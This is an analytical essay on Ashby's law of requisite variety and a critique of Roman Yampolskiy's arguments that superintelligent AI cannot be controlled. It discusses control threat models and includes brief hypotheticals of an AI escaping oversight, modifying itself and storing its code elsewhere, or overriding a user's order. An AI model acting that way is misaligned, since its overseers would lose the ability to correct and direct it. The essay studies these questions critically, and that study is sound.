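# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the claim that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled

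## What does Ashby's law of requisite variety say?

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something steady despite disturbances. Roughly, a regulator with only a few different responses cannot cancel a large range of disturbances, so the thing it regulates still varies. The theorem belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and biologists and management theorists took it up early. More recently, several writers, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, have used it to argue that people cannot control an AI far more capable than themselves. Whether that follows depends on details that the law's usual slogan leaves out.

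W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, directed research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. He set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook for biologists that requires only elementary algebra.

### Variety, disturbance, response, outcome

Variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set. A coin has a variety of 2 and a die a variety of 6. Ashby also uses the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits, so the coin has 1 bit and the die 2.585. The count depends on which differences an observer can detect or cares about. For example, a gambler who bets only on odd or even sees a variety of 2 in a die.

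One of Ashby's own examples, a water-bath with a thermostat, illustrates the other terms. The essential variable is the quantity that must stay within limits for regulation to succeed. Here it is the bath's temperature, which must stay between 36 and 37 °C. A disturbance, D, is anything that would push the temperature out of that range, such as a cold draught or a cold object dropped into the water. The thermostat is the regulator, and its response, R, is the heat it supplies. The outcome, E, is the temperature that results from the disturbance and the response together.

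Suppose a buyer tests two temperature-controlled baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the disturbances. Ashby holds that any good regulator likewise stops variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variable. A tortoise's shell does this passively, so that many different bites and blows have little effect on the animal. The law mainly concerns active regulation, as when a fencer without armour watches the opponent and meets each thrust with the right parry.

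### The law as a table game

Ashby models regulation as a two-player game played on a table of outcomes. The disturber moves first and picks a row. The regulator sees this choice and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is the outcome it wanted.

In Ashby's first table, which has three rows and three columns, the regulator can force any of the three possible outcomes. Ashby uses this case to connect regulation to control. If a controller names a target and a perfect regulator must obey, the controller gets that outcome whatever the disturber does. If regulation fails, the controller no longer controls the outcome.

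Most tables are less favorable to the regulator, and tables in general vary too much for a simple theorem. Ashby therefore adds the restriction that no outcome may appear twice in the same column. This excludes the easy cases in which the disturbance changes but the outcome stays the same without any change in the regulator's response. Under the restriction, two different disturbances that meet the same response always produce different outcomes.

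If the table has |D| rows and |R| columns, at least |D|/|R| different outcomes can occur, whatever strategy the regulator adopts. A strategy assigns one of the |R| columns to each of the |D| rows, so at least one column is assigned to |D|/|R| rows or more. The outcomes within that column all differ, so those rows produce at least |D|/|R| different outcomes.

In a small example, the disturbance d is a whole number from 0 to 5, and the regulator's response r can be 0, 2 or 4. The outcome is (d − r) mod 6, which means subtracting the response from the disturbance and adding 6 if the result is negative.

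| Disturbance | Response 0 | Response 2 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | **1** | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | **0** | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | **1** | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

No column contains a repeated outcome, so the theorem applies, and the minimum is 6/3 = 2 outcomes. The cells in bold achieve this minimum. The regulator subtracts the largest even number that doesn't exceed the disturbance, which sends every even disturbance to 0 and every odd one to 1. It can't reduce the outcomes to one, because subtracting an even number never turns an odd number into an even one.

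When variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The six disturbances have log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits of variety and the three responses have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585, so the minimum variety of outcomes is 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit, or two outcomes. In general, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), where V is variety in bits and E, D and R are the outcomes, disturbances and responses. Ashby's slogan "only variety can destroy variety" means that if the disturbances stay the same, this minimum can be lowered only by giving the regulator more responses.

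Ashby then relaxes the restriction, which allows for cases like the tortoise. Suppose an outcome may appear up to k times in a column. Then up to k disturbances can lead to the same result without any change of response, and the floor drops by log₂ k bits. Absorbing disturbances without a response is called buffering. In the example, suppose the differences between outcomes 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 don't matter. Each column now holds every outcome twice, so k is 2 and the last bit disappears (2.585 − 1 − 1.585 = 0), giving the regulator perfect control with the same strategy as before.

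### The law in terms of information

Counting disturbances gives each one equal weight, although some happen daily and others once in a century. It also relies on the regulator detecting each disturbance perfectly. Stating the law in terms of entropy removes both simplifications.

The entropy of the disturbances, H(D), is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which one will occur. The formula is H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d), where p(d) is the probability of disturbance d and Σ means the sum over all disturbances. Six equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 2.585 bits, the same as their variety. If one of the six occurs 95% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.4 bits, even though there are still six possible disturbances.

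The conditional entropy H(D|R) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who knows only the regulator's response. The mutual information, I(D;R) = H(D) − H(D|R), is the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance. In the table above, an onlooker who sees the regulator play 2 knows that the disturbance was 2 or 3. If all disturbances are equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains out of the original 2.585, so the response carries 1.585 bits.

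The derivation has three steps.

1. Extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average. Uncertainty about the outcome is therefore at least as large as it would be for someone who knows the response: H(E) ≥ H(E|R).

2. To know the response is to know the column. If no outcome repeats in that column, each outcome points back to exactly one disturbance, so uncertainty about the one equals uncertainty about the other: H(E|R) = H(D|R). If outcomes do repeat, some of the difference between disturbances vanishes by itself. Let K be the most that can vanish this way, in bits; when no outcome occurs more than k times in a column, K is at most log₂ k. Then H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K.

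3. By the definition of mutual information, H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

Chaining the three gives the form of the law that matters most for arguments about AI:

**H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K**

The uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty in the disturbances, minus the information the regulator's response carries about them, minus the uncertainty that buffering absorbs. For the example without buffering, this minimum is again 2.585 − 1.585 − 0 = 1 bit.

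Ashby gets there by another road. He writes the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response in two ways, H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), swaps the last term for H(E|R), which the column restriction makes at least as large, and ends with H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Since H(R) − H(R|D) is just another way of writing I(D;R), the two results agree. The extension with K follows in his next section. (A widely used web edition of the book misprints one term of the final line, with E where R should stand, which has probably puzzled a few readers.)

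When the response is a fixed function of the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and Ashby's floor simplifies to H(D) − H(R). This shorter version is easy to misuse, because having many responses doesn't help a regulator that cannot match them to the disturbance. If the regulator in the example cannot observe the disturbance and chooses among 0, 2 and 4 at random, its responses still have 1.585 bits of variety, but they carry no information about the disturbance, and all six outcomes remain equally likely.

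Ashby makes the same point when he says that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send the general intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's 10 million, which makes complete regulation impossible, at least if every enemy manoeuvre needs its own reply. The outgoing channel carries even less, because the general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

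The derivation doesn't specify how the regulator gets its information. The fencer reads the thrust before it lands. A thermostat usually corrects the water's temperature only after it has begun to fall, which is feedback control. The inequality limits both, though feedback can act only after a little of the disturbance has got through.

Later restatements match this, with small differences. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, gives V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, the counting form with buffering. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, apply the law to engineering AI systems. They measure variety by entropy and write the minimum variety of outcomes as the disturbances' variety minus the regulator's, or zero if that would be negative. They leave out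 buffering and state the minimum as an equation. Ashby sometimes describes the minimum this way too, but the proof establishes only a lower bound, and in some tables no regulator can reach it.

### Shannon's theorem on correcting errors

After finding the law, Ashby noticed that it was related to a result from telephone engineering, theorem 10 of Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the paper that founded information theory. If a wire carries 0s and 1s and sometimes garbles them, a second wire, called the correction channel, can carry instructions for repairing the damage. The theorem is about how much the second wire must carry.

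Shannon measures the information lost to noise by the equivocation, which is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent after seeing what arrived. The error rate is the wrong measure because if somebody cuts the main wire and the receiver tosses a coin for each symbol, half the symbols come out correct even though no information has arrived. Ashby works through Shannon's case of a wire that flips one symbol in a hundred, with 0s and 1s equally common. The pairs of sent and received symbols have an entropy of 1.081 bits and the received symbols alone have 1.000, so the equivocation is 0.081 bits per symbol. By theorem 10, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, a correction channel with at least that capacity can repair all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, given a suitable code, but a channel with less capacity cannot.

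Noise corresponds closely to the disturbance in regulation, and the correction channel to the regulator. The message that has to arrive is "no change", which has zero entropy, because the regulator's task is to keep the outcome constant. Ashby's 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted in 1991) is about this connection and its bearing on very complex systems. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, which takes its definition from Krippendorff, calls the theorem an isomorph of the law, meaning that the two have the same structure.

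Under Shannon's theorem, too little capacity guarantees failure, and enough capacity makes success possible. The law of requisite variety matches only the first half of this. A regulator with too little variety must fail, but one with enough may still be unable to succeed. The difference arises because Shannon's engineer can choose a code that makes good use of the available capacity, while Ashby's regulator cannot change the table, which Ashby describes as "the hard external world" together with anything internal that the regulator must take for granted.

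### What the law leaves open

Enough variety is therefore necessary for regulation but not sufficient. Suppose a control panel has six buttons, none of them connected to anything, and there are six possible disturbances. The floor on the number of outcomes is 6/6 = 1, which would be perfect regulation, but the actual number is six because pressing a button changes nothing.

Ashby's illustration of the theorem shows a less drastic gap. His table has nine rows and three columns, so the floor is three outcomes, but no strategy gets below five. One row has the same letter in all three cells, and that letter appears in no other row, so this row always adds one outcome. Another row shares no letter with any other and adds a second. The remaining seven rows need at least three more. Ashby says in the proof that he is interested only in the least variety possible if everything falls favourably, which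 doesn't happen in this table.

A regulator's success also depends on which responses it has, and a comparison of variety measures only how many. If 0 and 1 are the acceptable outcomes in the earlier example, the responses 0, 2 and 4 succeed against every disturbance. A regulator with the responses 0, 1 and 2 has the same variety, no column contains a repeat, and the best strategy still leaves two outcomes. But disturbance 4 can now lead only to 4, 3 or 2, and disturbance 5 only to 5, 4 or 3, so this regulator fails against two of the six disturbances.

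Outcomes can vary little and still be bad. A faulty thermostat that always drives the bath to 90 °C has eliminated the variety. Ashby requires a regulator to keep the variable within close limits and those limits to be the desired ones, but the law measures only the first. The entropy form can also miss rare disasters, because one that happens once in a million trials adds almost nothing to an average. Anyone who wants to rule disasters out altogether has to check the cells of the table.

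Perhaps the most common mistake is about what D stands for. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, a glossary entry taken from Umpleby, gives two readings of the law. The first is that the available information limits how much appropriate selection a regulator can perform, which is more or less the entropy form. The second is that the regulator must have at least as much variety as "the system being regulated". The theorem does not support this second reading as it stands. The rows of the theorem's table are disturbances, and they count against the regulator only to the extent that they would lead to different outcomes. A system may have any number of internal states that don't affect the essential variable, and the regulator doesn't need to respond to those.

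Another of Ashby's exercises illustrates this with a ship's bridge. The bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that such controls normally suffice, and Ashby asks the student to infer from this an upper limit on the disturbances. The gusts, traffic and shoals that the bridge must respond to therefore amount to no more than about 6.3 bits a second, although the sea around the ship has vastly more states than that.

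However, the law is broader than the small tables suggest. D can consist of several disturbances arriving at once, such as the traffic and gusts of wind that a cyclist must cope with together. The target can also have several conditions, as when Ashby's signalman has to bring a whole pattern of trains through his section without a collision. No invention can overturn the result, because it doesn't depend on any property of matter or machinery. Ashby compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. But the theorem implies nothing about an actual system until somebody fills in the table, which requires empirical work.

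### Why the law seems to threaten human control of AI

When the law is applied to AI control, the human is the regulator and the AI is the disturber. The human sees each of the AI's moves and responds, trying to keep essential variables such as human survival within limits. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, can presumably make many more different moves than its overseers have different responses, so the table has far more rows than columns. The overseers may also fail to understand what they see, in which case their responses carry little information about the AI's moves and I(D;R) is small. Either way, the minimum variety of outcomes rises, and if only a narrow range of outcomes is acceptable, some will fall outside it. Ashby drew a similar conclusion about dictators. By the law, he argued, Hitler's control over Germany, considered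 as regulation, amounted to only one man-power, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The conclusion looks worse for AI, since better technology cannot change a theorem about tables. But it holds only if the AI's extra moves lead to different outcomes, little buffering absorbs them, and the human can rely only on responding to each move as it comes.

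## How does Roman Yampolskiy use the law against control of superintelligence?

Roman Yampolskiy, founding director of the Cybersecurity Lab at the University of Louisville, argues at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Ashby's law takes up part of one passage in this long survey. Yampolskiy draws two arguments from Ashby's work there, and both depend on a strict idea of control that he sets up earlier. Neither is the argument readers might expect, that an AI can make more moves than its overseers can answer.

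### A worst case and a demand for certainty

Yampolskiy collects nearly forty published definitions of the AI control problem and condenses them into the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He then picks the version he considers hardest, controlling a superintelligence that repeatedly improves its own design. He points out that researchers in cryptography and computational complexity also concentrate on worst cases, and that anyone who solved this one could handle the easier ones.

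That inference works in only one direction, as Yampolskiy accepts. Even if no method can control a self-improving superintelligence, weaker systems may still be controllable. He says a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable because people can verify its source code, and he leaves the cases in between for future work. He concentrates on superintelligence because he expects advancing technology to force people to face it eventually, probably with only one chance to get it right.

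His standard for success is just as extreme. To have complete control of an AI, people must be able to set every relevant aspect of it. For example, they should be able to hold its IQ between 70 and 80, remove its ability to drive or remember faces, and give it any moral code or final goal they choose. They must also have the last word on what it does, and it must withstand hackers, malicious users and insiders. The AI must also be safe, and both safety and control must be 100% certain. Where human extinction is possible, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Below, "full control" means meeting this whole standard, including guaranteed safety.

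An argument against full control does not establish how close people can get to it. At times Yampolskiy suggests they can get fairly close. He describes a possible equilibrium in which people trade some of an AI's capability for some control, and says such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. In his conclusion he says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, but also that no controllable design for a superintelligence exists and that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail. The lack of a guarantee supports only the milder view that some risk always remains. He needs a further argument to show that less intelligent agents can never permanently control more intelligent ones, and the passage on Ashby is one of his attempts to supply it.

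### Four ways to stop a car

Before turning to other fields, Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control. He illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. |
| Implicit | It stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. |
| Aligned | It infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop. |
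| Delegated | It waits for no order and stops at a gym, because the passenger could benefit from a workout. |

The car decides more for itself in each successive row of the table. Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of the four types guarantees people both safety and control.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Gödel's incompleteness proof. In it, someone gives the AI the order "Disobey!" He reasons that the AI violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys, and so escapes control in both cases.

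The paradox arises only if the order refers to itself, since "disobey my next order" would cause no trouble. It shows that no agent can carry out every order that can be put into words. But this has nothing to do with superintelligence, because an obedient office clerk couldn't do so either. It also has little to do with safety. A car that answers "Disobey!" with an error message and keeps following every other order is as safe as it was before. Yampolskiy presents the paradox as a proof that safe explicit control is impossible, but it involves no harmful outcome.

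Yampolskiy's less formal objections to explicit control are better. Orders can conflict, human language is ambiguous, and a machine can follow an order literally in a way that defeats the order's purpose. The person giving the orders may also be malicious. These are reasons to be cautious about building a superintelligence that does exactly what anyone tells it, but they don't prove that superintelligence cannot be controlled.

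Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is a proposal by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would serve the wishes of this improved humanity, and people alive today might find those wishes unacceptable. The improved humans might even conclude that having children is wrong and let the species die out, which would leave people today with neither control nor safety.

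He extends this worry to any superintelligent adviser. He argues that its values must differ from ours because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. That seems wrong. A doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still be useful, because the doctor knows more about how to treat the illness. The worry about Yudkowsky's proposal may be sound, but it doesn't apply to every kind of delegation.

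Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and Yampolskiy sees each as trading some safety for some control. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. He compares being protected to being a baby, who is better off in the care of much more capable adults but is not in charge. A compromise might still offer a good deal of both safety and control, but the demand for certainty excludes it because it guarantees neither.

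In a fifth, hybrid option, a person and an AI merge into one system, which could give the human regulator more responses. Yampolskiy expects this to help only at first, because the AI part would improve and the brain wouldn't. The brain would become a bottleneck and eventually have no part in the decisions.

### Two sentences in a survey of impossibility results

In much of the paper, Yampolskiy surveys thirteen fields, from control theory and philosophy to astronomy and physics, and then fifteen difficulties from AI safety research. He reasons that if solving one problem requires solving another that is known to be unsolvable, the first problem is also unsolvable.

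That reasoning is valid, but Yampolskiy has to show in each case that controlling an AI requires solving the impossible problem, and in his survey he often doesn't. For example, he quotes a theorem that a classifier cannot in general meet three reasonable definitions of fairness at once, but doesn't explain why controlling an AI would require meeting all three.

Most of the entries consist largely of quotation. Yampolskiy quotes directly to avoid biasing the evidence toward his own conclusion. But he cannot reproduce whole papers. He admits that "in a way, we are forced to cherry-pick quotes" and encourages readers to read the originals.

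The law of requisite variety appears in the part on control theory, which opens with two standard properties. A system is controllable if a control signal can move it around its entire configuration space, and observable if its outputs are enough to determine its internal states. Some systems lack one or both, and perfect control can be unattainable even for fairly simple ones. But regulation in Ashby's sense requires less than controllability. For example, a pilot can keep an aircraft level without being able to put it into every position it could take.

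Yampolskiy then quotes statements about regulators, including a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a regulator of a certain ideal kind must be a model of the system it regulates. According to another quotation, the law of requisite variety determines the range of responses an effective regulator needs, but a model and enough responses still don't ensure effective regulation, let alone ethical regulation.

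Three more passages come from Ashby's 1958 paper on requisite variety. One concerns the limits of regulators that work by correcting errors. In another, Ashby applies the law to intelligence. Intelligence tests ask people to select the right answers from a set of possible ones, much as a regulator selects responses, so a person's intelligence cannot exceed their capacity to transmit information. If this is right, a superintelligence has a limit too, though presumably a much higher one. In the last passage, Ashby compares his law to the conservation of energy, which at first seemed only to forbid things such as perpetual motion but later proved very valuable to engineers. He hoped his own law would be similarly useful by leading scientists to new strategies for complex systems.

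Yampolskiy also quotes Touchette and Lloyd's result that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without information. This result closely resembles the entropy form of Ashby's law.

Yampolskiy's own argument takes two sentences (77 words) at the end of the passage. They contain no formula, and he doesn't estimate the variety of the AI, its overseers or the world. But each sentence makes a complete argument, and the two arguments are about different regulators.

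### The modelling argument: humans as the regulator

Just before these two sentences, Yampolskiy quotes Aliman and colleagues, who argue that an AI's ethical goals have to be a model of human ethical intuitions. There the machine models people. Yampolskiy replies that control has to go the other way, from people to machines. Spelled out, his argument is:

1. To control a superintelligence, people must act as its regulator.
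2. A regulator can succeed only if it has a model of the system it regulates.
3. People cannot model a superintelligence.
4. Therefore people cannot control a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy credits premise 2 to Ashby, but it comes from the theorem Ashby proved with Conant, not from the law of requisite variety. A regulator could have plenty of responses but lack a good model, or have a good model but too few responses. So the argument doesn't depend on the law, even though it appears in a passage about it.

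Yampolskiy's premise is also broader than the words he quotes to support it. Conant and Ashby write about a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple", but Yampolskiy applies the requirement to "successful control" in general. The difference matters because people could accept a regulator that is neither perfect nor as simple as possible.

The argument depends on an unstated assumption that "model" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Control might require only a rough model that covers whatever affects human survival, while people are unable to form a complete model of everything a superintelligence does. Both premises would then be true in some sense, but the conclusion wouldn't follow. Yampolskiy therefore needs a further premise that people cannot have the model that control requires. Whether that is true depends on how much understanding control takes.

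Yampolskiy supports premise 3 elsewhere in the paper with what he calls incomprehensibility, the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. This definition again requires complete understanding, and a person could fall short of that and still understand a great deal.

One might also object to premise 1 because people could use other AI systems to help regulate a superintelligence. Yampolskiy replies that the controlling mechanism would have to be at least as smart as the system it controls, so people would first need a controlled superintelligence to do the controlling, then another to control that one, and so on without end.

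The regress follows if a controller must always be at least as smart as what it controls, but that assumption is very close to what the argument was supposed to establish. If a slightly weaker system could reliably check a stronger one, the chain could start with people and work upward, and no regress would arise. Yampolskiy says he sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise. It is reasonable to ask this of people who want to build a superintelligence, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

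### The dilemma: the AI as the regulator

The other sentence does use the law of requisite variety. The real world, Yampolskiy writes, confronts a superintelligence with "nearly infinite possibilities", and to act safely among them it would have to be a "general knowledge creator". In full, the argument seems to be:

1. A superintelligence acting in the real world faces a nearly unlimited range of situations.
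2. To keep outcomes safe across that range, it needs a correspondingly large variety of responses.
3. Only a general intelligence that can create new knowledge has that much variety.
4. Nobody can limit the outputs of such an intelligence without removing variety that safety requires.
5. People control a system only if they can limit its outputs.
6. Therefore a superintelligence with enough variety to be safe is one that people cannot control.

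An AI with restricted outputs may stay under control, but it will meet situations it has no safe response to. Nobody can restrict an AI that can respond safely to everything.

Premise 2 applies the law with the AI as the regulator and the world around it as the source of disturbances, whereas in the modelling argument a human was the regulator and the AI was the thing to regulate. The AI's variety, which was a threat in that argument, would now let it keep outcomes within acceptable limits. Humans don't appear in the table of disturbances and responses. They come in only at premise 5, where they want to decide which columns the AI may use.

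Premise 2 is roughly what Ashby's theorem implies for situations that would otherwise lead to different outcomes. The dilemma depends mainly on premise 4, which does not follow from the theorem. The law sets only a minimum number of responses. An AI might have many more than safety requires, and some of them might never help. For example, a driver needs many manoeuvres to cope with traffic, but rarely needs to steer into a crowd.

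So Yampolskiy's unstated premise is that any limit strict enough to give people control would also remove responses that safety requires. He gives no reason for this in the passage. It might be true of some limits, such as a short list of permitted actions written in advance, which would probably omit something the AI turns out to need. For a limit that excludes only harmful actions, he would have to show that nobody can specify it or that nobody can enforce it, and neither claim is about variety.

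Premise 5 is also open to question. In the modelling argument, "control" meant keeping outcomes acceptable by responding to what the AI does, but in the dilemma it means restricting what the AI can produce. A person can also control something by choosing its goal and leaving the means open, as a client does with an architect. Yampolskiy mentions such methods early in the paper, calling them motivational control, and says that people probably have to build them in when they design the system. The dilemma as he states it does not address them.

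Together, the two arguments present the same choice between being respected and being protected. If people regulate the AI, which is close to explicit control, they fail because they can't model it. If the AI regulates the world for them, which is close to delegated control, it may keep them safe, but they no longer decide what it does. This may be why Yampolskiy puts such different arguments side by side without noting that the regulator has changed.

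### Where he does count states

Yampolskiy compares the number of states of a human and a machine once, in his discussion of incomprehensibility, where he quotes his earlier work on the space of possible minds. He says that every mind design corresponds to a whole number, so each is finite, but there are infinitely many designs, and some have far more states than others. A human mind has finitely many states, so some minds have more. Neither argument above makes this comparison, although people often attribute it to him.

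He then applies the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole. In the same way, a person cannot have a separate mental state for each state of a much larger mind. At least two of the larger mind's states will correspond to the same state in the person's head, and the person cannot tell them apart. Yampolskiy concludes that a human can never fully understand such a mind.

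This is in effect a count of variety, but it supports a claim about understanding. To draw a conclusion about control, one has to use it in premise 3 of the modelling argument, where "cannot model" then means "cannot represent every state separately". On that reading, the modelling argument would work only if a regulator had to distinguish every state of the system. Ashby's theorem doesn't require this, because states that make no difference to the outcome need no separate response.

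Near the end of the paper, Yampolskiy makes a second comparison of numbers, without referring to Ashby. He says that narrow AI, a system built for a limited task, has a finite space of choices, so people can at least in theory counteract all its possible mistakes. A general AI has an infinite space of possible decisions and failures, so infinitely many problems remain however many safety patches people apply. He describes AI safety research so far as "a fixed set of rules for an infinite set of problems". Security has the same imbalance, because defenders have to protect the whole space and an attacker needs only one way in.

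This part of the paper comes closest to the picture of a regulator with too few columns for its rows, and it shares that picture's weakness. An infinite number of possible decisions doesn't mean an infinite number of failures that each need a separate patch, since one rule can cover infinitely many cases. A fence around a field, for example, stops an animal from leaving by any of the infinitely many paths across it. The point about attackers survives this objection, because a fence with one gap is not much use. But an infinite number of paths doesn't by itself show that there must be a gap.

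### Later versions and the perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's argument from variety has hardly changed since 2020. A preprint dated 18 July of that year, *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, contains the same passage on control theory as the 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence: An Analysis of Limitations*. In the two sentences relevant here, the journal version changes "can't" to "cannot" and adds one "the". Both versions also include the four types of control and the "Disobey!" paradox.

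One small edit elsewhere did change the meaning. In the 2020 version, the improved humans of Yudkowsky's proposal would be "in control of AI". The journal version changed this to "in the control of AI", which means roughly the opposite. The earlier wording fits better, since Yampolskiy is arguing that the AI would serve these humans' wishes.

Yampolskiy's 2024 book for a general audience, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, covers uncontrollability in its sixth chapter, after chapters on topics including unpredictability, unexplainability and incomprehensibility, and unverifiability. He later described reaching his conclusion in a similar order, first arguing that individual tools people would need for control were impossible, and then that control itself was impossible.

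In interviews he has instead compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, reconstructs the argument he made on a podcast as eight premises, none of which involves variety. In this reconstruction, a perpetual motion machine is impossible, and controlling a superintelligence for ever would be like building a "perpetual safety machine". AI systems will keep learning, modifying themselves and interacting with malicious people. Guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex software. Formal verification never reaches complete certainty, and a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere. Finally, an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

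He made the comparison again in an interview with Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), recorded on 1 September. He said a perpetual safety machine would have to never "have a single slip up", however advanced the AI became and whoever attacked it. Hagens asked about his widely reported estimate of a more than 99% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Yampolskiy replied that the figure represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines don't correspond to anything in a model.

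Yampolskiy's recommendations have become stricter. In 2020 he wanted more people and money for AI safety research, and said that society should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also suggested combining many narrow systems instead of building one all-powerful AI. In The Great Simplification he still favours narrow tools, such as a model that only folds proteins, but says that general superintelligence must be permanently banned rather than paused.

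The perpetual safety machine argument is easier to follow than the passage on Ashby, and it doesn't require anybody to identify a regulator, but the comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. The conservation of energy rules out any machine that does work for ever without a supply of energy, including designs that nobody has thought of yet. The premise about software is a generalisation from experience, and it concerns bugs of every kind, although a system can contain many bugs without any of them leading to a catastrophe. In the passage Yampolskiy quoted in 2020, Ashby likened his law to the conservation of energy. But the law could play the same role in this argument only if it implied that a superintelligence necessarily produces disturbances that no arrangement of people, machines and safeguards can meet, and neither of Yampolskiy's two sentences shows that.

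## Who else argues from variety that humans will lose control?

People in online discussions of AI safety do make the simple argument from numbers of moves, which Yampolskiy doesn't use. The clearest version starts from a slightly different definition of requisite variety.

### Covering every disturbance

Ashby's theorem limits how far a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes, whether those outcomes are good or bad. The covering definition instead marks each cell of the table 1 if the outcome is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A set of responses controls a set of disturbances if, for every disturbance, it contains at least one response that leads to an acceptable outcome. The requisite variety of the disturbances is the number of responses in the smallest set that controls them.

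In the earlier table, with 0 and 1 as the acceptable outcomes, the responses 0, 2 and 4 cover all six disturbances. Each response covers at most two disturbances, so no smaller set would work, and the requisite variety is 3. The responses 0, 1 and 2 don't count as controlling the disturbances, even though there are also three of them.

Ashby's lower bound is a special case. If g outcomes are acceptable and no outcome occurs twice in a column, each response can deal with at most g disturbances, so |D| disturbances require at least |D|/g responses. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, each response can deal with up to gk disturbances, and the lower bound falls to |D|/(gk). Buffering therefore needs no separate term. A response that works against a thousand disturbances counts as one response, and adding a thousand more disturbances that it also handles would not change the requisite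 variety.

Imagine a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with four rooms, with a remote control on which each button sends the robot to one fixed room. The owner knows without trying it that a remote with three buttons can't send the robot to all four rooms. But this conclusion depends on each button standing for one room. If the robot responded to sequences of two presses, three buttons would give nine different messages. A single button would be enough if it set the robot to clean the whole flat, because the robot could then find the rooms by itself.

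The covering definition also assumes that the regulator knows which disturbance it faces. A fire brigade may own the right equipment for every kind of fire and still pour water on burning oil because the caller didn't say what was burning. If a regulator cannot tell two disturbances apart, it needs one response that works against both. Regulation therefore requires both a set of responses that covers every disturbance and information about which disturbance is present, which the entropy form of the law measures by I(D;R).

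### Answering an AI's questions

Suppose that a team of people supervises an AI with general intelligence. Assume, in the team's favour, that the AI reports truthfully and recognises every potential problem. It asks the team whenever it is unsure about a decision. In Ashby's terms, its questions are disturbances and the team's answers are responses. The AI keeps growing in size and complexity, but the speed at which people can think is limited. Four things could happen.

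1. The questions outgrow the people's capacity to answer them. People lose control, even though the AI wants them to have it.
2. The questions multiply, but people enhance their own minds and keep up.
3. The AI grows, but the number of important questions per day stays about the same.
4. The people have only a limited amount to tell the AI. Once it has learned what they want, it can do the rest without supervision.

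People who make this argument usually conclude that humans must greatly speed up their thinking or eventually surrender control. That conclusion holds only in the first two cases. In the third and fourth, people with ordinary brains keep control, or at least get what they want. The argument therefore depends on the last two cases being unlikely, and Ashby's law has no bearing on how likely they are.

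In the third case, for example, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day and refers 1% of them to people asks ten questions. If it grows to a million decisions a day and still refers 1%, it asks 10,000, which is too many for a small team. If the share it refers falls to one in 100,000, it again asks ten. So people can keep up if the share of difficult decisions falls as fast as the total rises. That would be extremely lucky if the AI learned nothing from the answers, but an AI that has asked whether it may read private letters shouldn't need to ask again about each letter.

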